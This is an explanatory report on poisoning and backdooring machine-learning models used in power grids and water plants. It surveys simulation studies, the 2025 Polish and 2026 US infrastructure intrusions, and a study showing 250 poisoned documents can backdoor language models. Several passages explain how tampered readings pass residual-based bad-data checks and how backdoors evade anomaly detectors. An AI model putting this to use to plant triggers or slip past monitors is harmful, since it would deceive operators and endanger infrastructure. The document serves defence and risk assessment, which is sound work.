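Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. The poisoned training examples pair the trigger with a wrong answer, and the model learns the association. The model performs normally on ordinary data, so testing it without the trigger doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the live input. Most research on backdoors concerns images, but *Mind the Intention* (2026) applies the idea to the forecasts that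 guide local distribution networks.

The categories can be hard to apply. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on intrusion detectors in industrial plants under availability poisoning, but the attack Kravchik and colleagues describe fits targeted poisoning better. It is meant to hide one planned intrusion, such as a false water level that lets a tank overflow, without changing how the detector responds to normal operation. A utility that watched only the detector's overall false-alarm rate would miss the poisoning.

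### Changing labels and changing measurements

The classification also separates attackers by what they can alter. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels, for example from "theft" to "no theft". Vassilev and colleagues note that a simple version may need a large share of the records to degrade a whole model. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can change the examples but not their labels. An electricity thief is in this position, because the thief controls the meter but the utility labels its data. The term "clean-label" is slightly misleading here, because the utility's label may well be wrong.

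For demand forecasting, the distinction between false labels and false inputs nearly disappears. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each training example pairs the load at one moment with load, weather and time data from a fixed number of earlier steps. A single false load reading is therefore the label in one example and an input in several others. With 24 hours of hourly history in each example, one false reading enters 25 examples. An attacker who falsified 1% of the readings, well spaced, could affect about a quarter of the examples, although in most of them only one input out of many would be wrong.

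Training on accurate inputs with false labels teaches a model wrong answers. If the labels are accurate but an input is false, the model mostly learns to rely less on that input. For example, random tampering with past temperatures would make a forecasting model respond too weakly to cold weather. Consistent tampering can instead teach the model a wrong relationship between the input and the label.

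### False data injection

Attackers can also target the control room directly by tampering with live measurements. State estimation includes a check that should catch this tampering. For example, consider a substation that feeds two lines, with three meters measuring the flow into line A, the flow into line B, and the total. The true readings are 60, 40 and 100 MW.

Suppose line A carries 60 MW, line B carries 40, and a third meter measures the total of 100. When the meter on line A breaks and reads 90, the readings no longer add up. If the software weights all three meters equally, its closest fit is 80 MW on line A and 30 on line B, for a total of 110. Each meter is then 10 MW away from the estimate, and the software raises an alarm. But if someone changes line A's reading to 90 and the total to 130, the readings add up. The software then estimates 90 and 40 with no discrepancy, and the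 operator sees 30 MW that does not exist.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the general case with a simplified linear model of the grid:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the grid's unknown state (usually a list of voltage angles), and e is the measurement error. H is a table of numbers that converts a state into the readings it should produce, and it depends on the network's layout and properties. In the small example, x is (60, 40), and H gives the two flows as the first two readings and their sum as the third. A grid needs at least as many meters as unknowns, and any extra meters make a consistency check possible.

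The software calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to more precise meters. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the residual's overall size exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data. Engineers set τ so that ordinary meter noise seldom causes a false alarm.

Now suppose an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change to the state. These are exactly the extra readings that such a change would have produced, so the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

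$$(z+Hc)-H(\hat{x}+c)=z-H\hat{x}$$

which is the old one. In the example, c is (30, 0) and Hc is (30, 0, 30). The check tests whether the readings agree with each other, and a false state that obeys the network's equations passes it as easily as a true one. A lower threshold would not help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual.

This is much harder to do on a real grid than in the algebra. Liu and colleagues stress that the attacker has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes with daily maintenance and is normally available only in control centres. The attacker must also alter meters in protected places such as substations. In their simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually had to compromise 10 meters to shift one chosen quantity. The linear model is also less accurate for large systems, and an experienced operator may notice something wrong.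 Later researchers have relaxed the requirement for full knowledge. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes methods that infer the grid's structure from historical measurements. A utility therefore has reason to control who can read its archive as well as who can edit it.

### From a deceived control room to a poisoned model

Agah and colleagues noted that false data injection and data poisoning overlap, and treated poisoning as the term more specific to machine learning. One act of tampering can be both, since false data injection refers to where the attacker interferes and data poisoning refers to the effect on training.

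Altered readings can enter the training data through the historian, the server in a control system that stores sensor and state data. Readings altered by Hc raise no alarm, so the historian saves them with nothing to mark them as bad. An analyst who retrieves them months later finds that the measurements agree with the state estimate.

The harm depends on what the model is learning. The altered readings z + Hc and the estimate x̂ + c describe a state the grid could have been in, so a neural network that learns only to convert a complete set of measurements into a state would learn nothing false from the pair. But models that learn what usually happens are at risk. A forecaster would learn from demand that never occurred, and an intrusion detector would learn to treat the attack as normal operation.

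State estimators that work from few sensors belong in the second group. *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System* (Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for an unnamed US utility. Phasor units directly monitor about 133 of the 1,493 buses (connection points) in the study, or 9%, and the estimator infers the rest from patterns in past data. To create training data, the researchers used about 70 archived control-room snapshots to estimate how much each load varied, then drew 25,000 artificial combinations of loads and calculated the resulting voltages with standard software.

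Moshtagh and colleagues did not study poisoning, but their method shows how far one false record could spread. A falsified load in one snapshot would influence about one in 70 of the values drawn for that load, or some 360 of the 25,000 scenarios. Every scenario would still satisfy the network's equations, and the false values would have no timestamps linking them to the original record. The system also replaces live measurements that fail its checks with values based on the training data, so a poisoned training set could affect the corrections too. The researchers report that the approach tolerates moderate errors in the archive. That is reasonable for random errors, which partly cancel, but less reassuring for errors chosen to push values in the same direction.

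Other ways of preparing the training data have the same weakness. *Data-Driven Learning-Based Optimization for Distribution System State Estimation* (2018) notes that a network trained to copy an existing state estimator inherits that estimator's inaccuracies. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests cleaning archived data offline and having people verify it. If the cleaning relies on the residual, a change of the form Hc passes again, and only the human review might catch it.

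A brief attack would usually have little effect on a forecasting model. Three falsified hours make up 0.03% of a year of hourly data, so the averaging rule suggests a similarly small shift. They matter more to a model that learns from a small selection of records, such as the 100 hours of highest demand, where they would make up 3% of the data.

Repeated retraining removes some of that protection. In the set-up that Kravchik and colleagues studied, the detector learns only from data that triggered no alert, so its own alerts determine what it is trained on. Each falsified batch it accepts can widen the range of readings it treats as normal, and it then uses that wider range to screen the next batch.

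### What access each attacker needs

Poisoning requires some way into the training data, and each route depends on a particular lapse in data governance.

| What the attacker can reach | What the attacker can change | The governance failure |
|---|---|---|
| Their own meter | Consumption readings, but not labels | The utility labels customers "honest" without inspecting them |
| Inspection and repair records | Labels | One person can enter or edit a finding with no second check and no log of the change |
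| Sensors or the control-room archive | Measurements, including those used as labels | Retraining takes in archived data automatically, without independent checks or anyone's approval |
| A vendor's or weather service's feed | Inputs such as temperature | Nobody owns the external data or compares it with another source |
| A public data set or downloaded model | Examples, labels or the model itself | The utility keeps no provenance record and does not verify what it downloaded |
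| One site in a federated learning scheme | The updates that site sends | The coordinator accepts updates without testing them or auditing the sites |

A customer's own meter is the easiest to reach and gives the least power, although thieves can shift a model collectively without ever cooperating.

Altering inspection records gives an attacker more influence over the model, because a small number of labels can determine what it learns about a whole district. The attacker may be an employee authorized to open the file, in which case controls on outsiders would not help.

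Utilities don't control the weather feeds they use. Agah and colleagues describe forecasting software that fetches temperatures automatically from an online service, and cite work in which an evasion attack on an already trained model badly distorted the forecast with temperature errors of about a degree. If the utility also saves the feed and retrains on it, the false temperatures become training data.

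A utility that downloads a model is exposed to every earlier choice its developer made. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a supplier could hide malicious code in a component, and that an attacker with little money could control part of some public data sets. Retraining a downloaded model on clean local data may not remove a backdoor, because researchers have designed some that survive when a user retrains only the last few layers. A matching checksum does not rule out poisoning either, since the supplier's own copy may already have been poisoned.

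Federated learning appeals to utilities because customers are reluctant to share detailed consumption data. Each site trains on its own records and sends only a model update. The coordinator averages these updates, so one corrupted site has limited influence on the shared model. Vassilev and colleagues report that degrading the whole model usually requires control of a large share of the sites, but causing a narrower error can take far fewer. The coordinator cannot inspect the raw data behind a suspicious update, so if the sites have not kept provenance records, nobody can trace the fault to its source.

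## How much damage have poisoning experiments on infrastructure models done?

Nearly all the evidence on the harm poisoning could do comes from simulation. Researchers take a public data set or a standard test network, corrupt part of the training data, retrain the model and compare it with a clean copy. The damage they report ranges from almost nothing to errors of several hundred per cent, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the experiments let the attacker do.

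### Backdoored forecasts on local networks

The most detailed recent experiment is *Mind the Intention*, from June 2026. A company that runs a local power network forecasts the next day's solar and wind output, and planning software uses the forecast to schedule the equipment. The researchers planted a backdoor in the forecasting model, so that a trigger in the recent data made it produce a false forecast designed to spoil the schedule. They measured the harm by running each schedule against the true solar and wind output.

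The experiments covered three planning tasks. Voltage control sets transformers and capacitors so that the wires waste little power and voltages stay within 5% of their normal level. Economic dispatch finds the cheapest way to run batteries and buy power from the main grid. The third task combines the other two and also schedules electric car charging. Each task ran on 200 scenarios for each of four standard test networks, which have 13, 33, 69 and 123 connection points.

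The main measure is the gap, which is how much worse a schedule scores than the best one possible with perfect knowledge of the day. A gap of 0.10 means 10% worse. These are the averages over the four networks:

| Task | Gap, clean model | Gap, backdoor triggered | Voltage violations, clean model | Voltage violations, backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 | 0.873 | 0.12% | 0.80% |
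| Economic dispatch | 0.013 | 0.185 | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Combined, with car charging | 0.031 | 0.278 | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The voltage-control score adds the power lost in the wires to penalties for voltages outside the permitted range, so the gap of 0.873 is not a rise in cost. A few bad voltages can raise the score a lot. Economic dispatch is easier to interpret because its score is an operating cost. The network cost 1.3% more to run with a clean model than it would have with perfect knowledge, and 18.5% more when the backdoor was triggered.

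Voltages left the permitted range three to six times as often under attack, but the average violation rate stayed below 1%. The highest single rate was 1.14%, for voltage control on the 33-point network.

The paper traces one case in detail, the combined task on the 33-point network. The false forecast overstated solar output, so the batteries did not charge enough, the network bought power at peak prices, and many cars had their evening charging cut back or interrupted. The transformer and capacitor settings did not change. If the network could not interrupt car charging, the planning software found no workable schedule. The paper notes that the outcome depends on how a particular utility has set up its network, which the study did not examine.

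The backdoor was hard to notice. On ordinary data, the backdoored model's average error was 4 to 6% higher than the clean model's on the three larger networks and 16% higher on the smallest, and a utility would have no clean copy to compare it with. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data had AUCs of 0.504 and 0.505 on the poisoned data, where guessing gives 0.5. The same detectors scored 0.78 and 0.82 against an older, cruder poisoning method. Checks for physical impossibilities, such as solar output at night, found almost none.

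The researchers describe some limits of their study. They searched for damaging forecasts by trying different settings and do not claim to have found the worst one. They considered only one attacker and assumed that an independent vendor manages each data stream or model. They don't state what share of the training records they altered, although they criticise the older method for altering half.

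### Longer forecasts, fault detection and dispatch

Earlier backdoors in forecasting models could control at most 12 time steps. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended this to 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly data. They poisoned 10% of the training samples and tested six forecasting models on seven public data sets, one of which covers electricity load.

The researchers measured the average distance between the model's forecast and the attacker's false pattern, so a lower number means a more successful attack. On the electricity-load data, the distance averaged 0.77 for clean models and 0.26 for backdoored ones, on the study's scale. Across all the data sets, backdooring the models raised the error on clean inputs by only 0.7% on average. Two anomaly detectors flagged the tampered inputs about as often as clean ones, but the researchers did not test the detectors on the electricity-load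 data.

Xiang and colleagues report that the attack still worked with 1% of the samples poisoned. An intruder who altered 1% of a utility's archive could not expect the same result, because the attacker in this experiment runs the outside platform that trains the model and can give poisoned samples extra weight during training. In a test on data from electricity transformers, with 10% of samples poisoned, the distance was 0.78 for a clean model, 0.31 for the full attack, and 0.56 for the attack with the standard training objective, so using the standard objective removed more than half of the effect.

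In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (May 2026) planted a backdoor in a model that detects faults on a simulated 123-point network. When the trigger was present, the model classified overvoltages and voltage drops as normal operation. The attacker could alter training data and take some part in the training. They report that the attack succeeded with 10% of the data poisoned and grew stronger at higher shares, up to 40%, but they show this in charts without giving success rates. On ordinary data, accuracy was 0.87 for the clean model and 0.84 for the backdoored one, so even the clean model falls some way short of what a control room would rely on.

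*Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) reported high attack success rates in simulation, while the model stayed accurate on clean data.

The largest errors come from a study of dispatch. About every 15 minutes, dispatch software calculates the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading any line. Researchers are developing neural networks that learn from past solutions to do this much faster. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) poisoned three such designs, using 200 examples from a simulated network with 200 connection points. The attacker knew the data and roughly how the model worked, and changed the demand figures in the training data by up to 75% so that the model would recommend too much generation.

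Two of the three designs failed badly under the attack. For the design that trains the network with penalties for breaking physical limits, the average gap from the cheapest solution rose from 0.11 to 2.20. For the design that corrects the network's answers after the network produces them, it rose from 0.02 to 2.77. Both designs' answers were almost within the grid's physical limits before the attack and far outside them after it. The third design converts every answer into one that the grid can carry out, so it never broke a limit, and its gap rose from 0.04 to 0.11.

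This is better evidence about the three designs than about the likely damage. The researchers chose the 75% limit because they thought operators would notice demand figures that had doubled or fallen to zero, and because most values in their data set were small. But a utility would probably also notice a reading of 175 megawatts at a substation that normally uses 100. The attack also seems to have moved every demand figure to its limit, whereas most poisoning studies alter a small share of records.

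### Intrusion detectors at a water-treatment plant

Researchers often test intrusion detectors on data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that a Singapore university built for security research. These detectors usually learn only from normal operation. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when attack records get into the supposedly normal training data.

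This can happen without a sophisticated attacker, for example if someone exports the wrong hours from the archive or the attack labels are misaligned with the readings. The researchers added attack records equal to 1, 3, 5 or 10% of the normal training records. They chose these at random in some tests and chose the ones most similar to normal operation in others. In a third set of tests, they added random noise to normal records.

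They scored 11 detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were genuine with the share of attack records the detector caught. A perfect score is 1. The table lists eight of them, with the lowest score each got in the 12 tests.

| Detector | How it judges a new reading | F1, clean training data | F1, worst test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Tries to reconstruct the last 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.439 |
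| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded its surroundings are | 0.876 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based detector | Compares the angles to nearby records | 0.874 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder | Tries to reconstruct the single reading | 0.867 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures the distance to the fifth-closest record | 0.848 | 0.200 |
| Support vector machine | Draws a boundary around normal records | 0.814 | 0.746 |
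| Principal components | Summarises normal variation in a few patterns | 0.813 | 0.768 |
| Isolation forest | Counts the random splits needed to separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 0.733 |

Adding randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the normal data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 from 0.848 to 0.335 and the sequence autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.440. The three detectors that rely on nearby records missed 14 to 23% of attack records when their training data was clean, and more than 70% in at least one of the poisoning tests.

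Detectors that rely on nearby records are fragile because a single moment of an attack in the "normal" set can make similar readings look harmless by giving them a close neighbour. Principal components analysis summarises the whole data set, so a small share of odd records changes the summary only slightly. Random noise had little effect on any detector, but the researchers tried only one fairly mild level, and they warn that coordinated or persistent changes to sensor readings could have a larger effect.

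The experiment probably overstates the damage for some detectors. For most of them, Ozbek and colleagues divided the records at random, so one moment of an attack could go into the training data and the next into the test, giving the detector an almost identical "normal" record for comparison. The sequence autoencoder had a stricter test, with the data split by time, but its added attack records came from the randomly divided pool, so some may date from its test period. The results are therefore a good guide to what happens when an intruder repeats an attack already in the archive, but a new kind of attack might still stand out. The researchers also note that they used a single plant's data and set the alarm thresholds on clean records, which a utility with a contaminated archive might not have.

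An earlier study of the same plant, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), came to a different conclusion. It tried to poison a neural-network detector that keeps retraining on new data, so that the detector would accept ten attacks from the SWaT data set. Most of these attacks faked sensor values so extreme that poisoning was impossible, and the researchers had to weaken them before testing. For three attacks, adding two related sensors to the model prevented poisoning completely. The researchers concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated". Kravchik and colleagues later reported successful attacks on both synthetic and real industrial data.

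The 2020 and 2026 experiments differ mainly in whether poisoned records were screened before training. In the 2020 experiment, as in the work of Kravchik and colleagues, the detector screened its own training data, so the attacker had to shift the readings a little at a time. The retrained detector also had to avoid false alarms on normal data. In the experiment by Ozbek and colleagues, the attack records were already in the training set, unscreened. Screening is a matter of data governance, and in these experiments it seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

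### Consumption models, grid events and shared models

The older studies cover more kinds of model, with less detail on the consequences.

Billah, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Bi-level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data*, attacked three kinds of linear regression that predict a household's appliance electricity use. The data came from sensors in one low-energy house and a nearby weather station. The attacker falsified some readings on their way to the server, then added poisoned records to the training set. The paper considers attackers who knew the training data and attackers who had to work from a substitute.

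At one moment when the appliances used 580 watt-hours, the clean model predicted 579.96. Poisoning 1% of the data changed the prediction by 23 to 44%, depending on the type of regression. The change was 129 to 146% with 5% of the data poisoned, and 264 to 288% with 10%.

Doubling 1% of the records would raise a simple average by only 1%. A regression can move much further because a few records with extreme inputs can tilt the whole fitted line. But these percentages are weak evidence of typical damage because they describe a single moment, when the clean prediction happened to be almost exactly right. For one type of regression, the change was 91% with 2% of the data poisoned but only 71% with 3%, so chance seems to have played a considerable part.

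*Poisoning Attack against Event Classification in Distribution Synchrophasor Measurements* (Kamal, Shahsavari and Mohsenian-Rad, 2021) used real grid measurements in an attack on a model that decides whether a disturbance began on a local power line or elsewhere in the grid, based on data from two phasor units on that line. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the model and test it on real events, which were labelled using field knowledge and the utility's logs. Kamal and colleagues assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model and its training data, and added poisoned points amounting to 10, 20 or 30% of the training set.

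Poisoning reduced accuracy by an amount that depended on which measurements the model used. Models with a curved boundary between the two classes lost more accuracy than those with a straight one, although a curved boundary usually works better on clean data. The real data make this a fairer test of the model than most, but the poisoned points were artificial. In one example, 40 of the 250 training points (16%) were poisoned. To do this to a working utility, an attacker would have to insert 40 events that never happened into records that its engineers had checked against their own logs.

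In much of the work on demand forecasting, researchers falsify past loads without optimising the changes. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025), which mainly presents a defence, simulates tampering by raising a random share of past loads by a fixed percentage. A 2024 review by Agah and colleagues describes a more deliberate attack, in which Liang and colleagues (2019) altered past loads, past temperatures or both. All three versions harmed the forecasts, even with attack detectors in place. The review also covers a study in which poisoned data fooled models that detect electricity theft, but it gives no error figures for either study.

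There is even less evidence on federated models, which many sites train together. The review describes one experiment from 2022, by Qureshi and colleagues, on a federated model that forecasts demand. They assumed that attackers controlled some of the sites and sent false updates to the central server. A customer or technician who falsifies meter readings changes a site's update only indirectly, through that site's own training, so the experiment can't show how much damage falsified readings would do to a shared model.

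### Whether the results would carry over to a real utility

Most of these experiments assume an attacker with a great deal of knowledge or access. Agah and colleagues (in the 2025 study of dispatch) and Kamal and colleagues gave the attacker detailed knowledge of the data and the model, and Xiang and colleagues gave the attacker control of the training itself. Some of this is realistic, because small utilities mostly buy their models, and a dishonest employee at a vendor could have the access that Xiang and colleagues describe. An outsider who breaks into an archive would normally have much less.

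According to *Mind the Intention*, the attacker needs no knowledge of how the utility's model works. But its method trains the forecasting model and the trigger together, and the model it tests appears to be the one trained this way. A different model that a utility trained on the same poisoned data might learn a weaker backdoor or none, and the study does not measure this.

An attacker who can put a trigger into live readings may not need a backdoor, because false readings can mislead a clean model too. *Mind the Intention* tested one attack that altered only the live data. In voltage control, its gap was 0.289, compared with 0.873 for the backdoor. In economic dispatch, its gap was 0.103, compared with 0.185 for the backdoor. However, the attack on live data targeted an older type of forecasting model, so the comparison does not isolate what the poisoning added.

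The test networks are small. In *Mind the Intention*, the 33-point network has two solar sites and two wind sites, so one false forecast can cover much of the local generation. A utility with thousands of rooftop panels would be less exposed, unless a single vendor forecast all of them. In all three tasks, the 123-point network had the smallest gap under attack. For voltage control, the gap was 0.45, compared with 1.23 on the 33-point network. The networks also have different equipment, so size may not be the reason, but the results don't support assuming that damage grows with network size. The solar and wind scenarios came from a data set built for the 33-point network, so the other three networks used weather and output data that weren't made for them.

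None of these experiments included a human operator. In *Mind the Intention*, the planning software fixed the car-charging schedule and the main equipment settings a day ahead, and the simulation carried them out regardless of conditions that day. In practice, staff would see by late morning that the solar panels were producing less than forecast, and would probably have time to charge the batteries before evening. They might also compare the forecast with another vendor's or use operating reserves. In the 2025 dispatch study, some of the poisoned models recommended output so far outside the grid's limits that a simple automatic check would have rejected it.

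Automatic checks may fail, though. *Mind the Intention* tested two detectors and a set of physical rules, and its backdoor passed almost all of them. Nobody has shown whether experienced staff would do better. A false forecast that resembles a real day, as the paper's does, would be harder to spot than one that breaks the laws of physics.

Most studies of forecasting models report the size of the forecast error, not the harm it causes. *Mind the Intention* is the main evidence that a larger error does not always do more harm. In voltage control, its attack did 5.2 units of damage to the schedule for each unit by which it moved the forecast, compared with 2.6 for an earlier backdoor that aimed only to match a false pattern. In one comparison, the new attack moved the forecast less than the earlier one and still caused a larger loss.

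Timing is much of the reason. Suppose a forecast overstates solar output by 5 megawatts for one hour. At ten in the morning, the operator can make up the difference cheaply from the main grid. At five in the afternoon, just before people come home and plug in their cars, the operator has to buy the missing power at the day's highest price. The average daily error is the same in both cases. When the researchers removed the timing component of their attack, the gap in voltage control fell from 0.87 to 0.68.

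A utility that monitors only its average forecast error could therefore overlook the more harmful of two attacks. Conversely, a large change in a forecast may do little harm. Billah and colleagues found the most striking number in the older studies, a 288% change in one house's predicted consumption, but did not connect it to any decision that a utility or household would make.

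## Has anyone poisoned infrastructure AI outside the laboratory?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning the training data of an AI system in a power grid, a waterworks or other critical infrastructure. People have falsified meter readings, control programs and operators' displays, and some of the false data may have ended up in a training set. But as far as is publicly known, none of them was trying to change a model.

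Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, describes four prominent cases of data poisoning, none of which involves infrastructure. In 2016, users changed the behaviour of Microsoft's Tay chatbot by how they talked to it. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has put propaganda where developers may collect it for training. The third case is a 2018 research study of a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The fourth, from 2023, concerns Wikipedia and LAION, public data sets that many developers use.

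Hershkovitz's claim that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" is fair for chatbots, but his energy-sector examples are still hypothetical, such as a poisoned forecast that leaves a grid short of power in a heatwave. *SoK*, a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), also uses an invented grid example. In it, an attacker corrupts a document that a control-room assistant consults, and a hurried operator accepts the assistant's unsafe switching advice.

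Incident databases don't settle whether anyone has poisoned infrastructure AI outside the laboratory. The volunteer-run AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It collects published reports, such as France 24's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn* (2025), so it can't include events that nobody has made public. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in AI models, but it concerns language models, and its summary of a news article is AI-generated.

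### How much the silence is worth

Silence is good evidence only if a real attack would probably have become public. Let p be the probability someone gives, before looking, that a poisoning attack on infrastructure has happened, and d the probability that such an attack would have come to light. After finding no report, the probability should be

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{no report})=\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

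Suppose p, the probability that an attack has happened, is 20% before we account for the absence of public reports. That absence lowers p to about 2% if nine attacks in ten would become public, but only to 19% if one in twenty would.

For most kinds of poisoning, the chance that an attack would be discovered and reported is probably low. Backdoored forecasting models were hard to notice even in the laboratory. Hershkovitz points out that errors from a poisoned forecasting model look like ordinary drift, so engineers might retrain the model without investigating the cause. Few operators would have a duty to report a corrupted model even if they found one.

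An attack in Poland shows that operators can misread even a very visible failure. On the morning of 29 December 2025, a steam turbine stopped at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, so the company assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, knew of similar events and investigated it as a possible attack. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the inquiry took more than three months and confirmed that an attacker had stopped the turbine. The public learned of the attack on 8 August 2026, when the agency announced its findings in *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

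The evidence was also nearly lost. Staff reset the affected controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The attacker had also wrecked the device used to enter the plant. If a company can mistake a stopped turbine for a contractor's error, it could easily blame the weather for a forecast that is 3% too low.

Investigators examine large blackouts closely, so the lack of public reports is stronger evidence that poisoning has not caused one. It is only weak evidence that no small or unused backdoors exist.

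### Tampered meters

Electricity thieves are the clearest real-world source of deliberately false data in utility records. In West Java, field officers using Haramaini and colleagues' model found theft at about 8,900 addresses. Whether thieves alter the meter or connect a wire ahead of it, the utility records less electricity than the customer used.

Meter readers still visit most West Java homes, so these cases are not evidence of hacked smart meters. Attackers might also hack smart meters remotely. pv magazine summarises a review by Moroccan researchers that lists meters and sensors among the devices attackers could exploit to spread malware or steal data, but the review classifies threats and does not document such an attack.

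Thieves could easily supply as much false data as many laboratory attackers do. If 1% of the 2.26 million West Java customers labeled honest were stealing, the model would learn from about 22,600 mislabeled examples. In the water-treatment experiments, adding mislabeled attack records equal to 1% of the normal data ruined some intrusion detectors, although a theft-detection model might well tolerate more.

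Electricity theft alone isn't poisoning, because the thief isn't targeting the model and so doesn't choose the records that would influence it most. It would be poisoning if a thief lowered the meter readings a little each month so that a regularly retrained detector learned to classify them as normal.

### Wind, solar and heat plants in Poland

The December 2025 attack also hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a much larger heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. It came during snowstorms and low temperatures. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* compares the attacks to arson because their purpose was purely destructive.

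The attackers entered the wind and solar farms' networks through remote-access devices that were reachable from the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Many of the controllers still had their factory passwords. The attackers uploaded corrupted software to some controllers, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. The farms kept generating electricity but lost contact with the local grid operators. According to CERT Polska, losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time.

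At the large plant, attackers had been inside the office network on and off since at least March 2025. They stole passwords and took a particular interest in computers with "scada" in their names. On 29 December they tried to wipe the plant's machines, but security software blocked the attempt.

The attackers reached the smaller plant by a route that CERT Polska had never seen in a real attack. They broke into a wind farm and took over its mobile router, which connected to a private mobile network the local grid company used to communicate with its sites. Any device on that network could contact any other, and the attackers found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password. They spent a week exploring the plant's systems before switching its controllers off and locking them with a password.

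Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

This was sabotage of equipment, and its main effect on data was to remove them. A farm that cannot send measurements leaves a gap in the grid company's archive. Gaps are easier to notice than plausible false values, and the date of this gap is public.

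The attack matters more for what it shows about intruders' access. An intruder who can explore a plant's systems for a week, or an office network for months, may have time to alter stored measurements. These attackers chose immediate damage, which didn't require waiting for a model to retrain or knowing whether anyone relied on it.

In guidance published after the Polish power grid hack, CISA warned that many industrial networks still use old protocols that lack basic checks on who sent a message or whether it was changed. An attacker could therefore impersonate a device or alter a message sent to one, according to ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack*.

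### Altered controllers and displays in the United States

The 2026 intrusions in the United States came closer to poisoning, because the attackers falsified data that operators relied on. The FBI and six other agencies published the advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) on 7 April and last updated it on 22 July. A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. Since at least March, a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting controllers that their owners, including local governments, water utilities and energy companies, had left reachable from the internet.

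The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect and copy the project files, which contain the controller's instructions. They changed or deleted some of these instructions and altered the data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone receiving a warning. At one site, the attackers left the normal process instructions in place but added others that overrode the safety limits. In a few cases, the attacks disrupted operations and cost the victims money.

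Whether false data of this kind could reach a model depends on where the attacker changes them. Suppose a tank is 90% full and the screen shows 60%. The archive may still hold the correct value if the attacker altered only the screen, but it would probably record 60% if the attacker altered the value in the controller.

Disabling an alarm can mislead a model even when every sensor reading is correct. A developer who trains an intrusion detector on normal operation might select the hours when no alarm sounded. With the alarm off, hours when the tank was dangerously full would count as normal, and the detector would learn to accept them. Restoring the controller's original program would not remove those hours from the archive.

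The intrusions could have contaminated a model in these ways, but the agencies did not report that they did. The attack fits the definition of false data injection because it gave operators a false picture of their equipment. It would count as poisoning only if the attackers had also targeted a model's training.

### Language models and 250 documents

The strongest experiment outside infrastructure comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents when a language model trains on more text. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model.

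Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest normally trained on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every size of model with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The researchers measured success by how unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant a noticeable failure, and the increases exceeded 200. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than the percentage when they fine-tuned finished models, even when they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples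 to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of backdoors and did not test whether those planted in early training survive the safety training that developers normally add later. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. Gibberish would also alert a model's users, whereas someone attacking a control room would want advice that looks sensible but is wrong.

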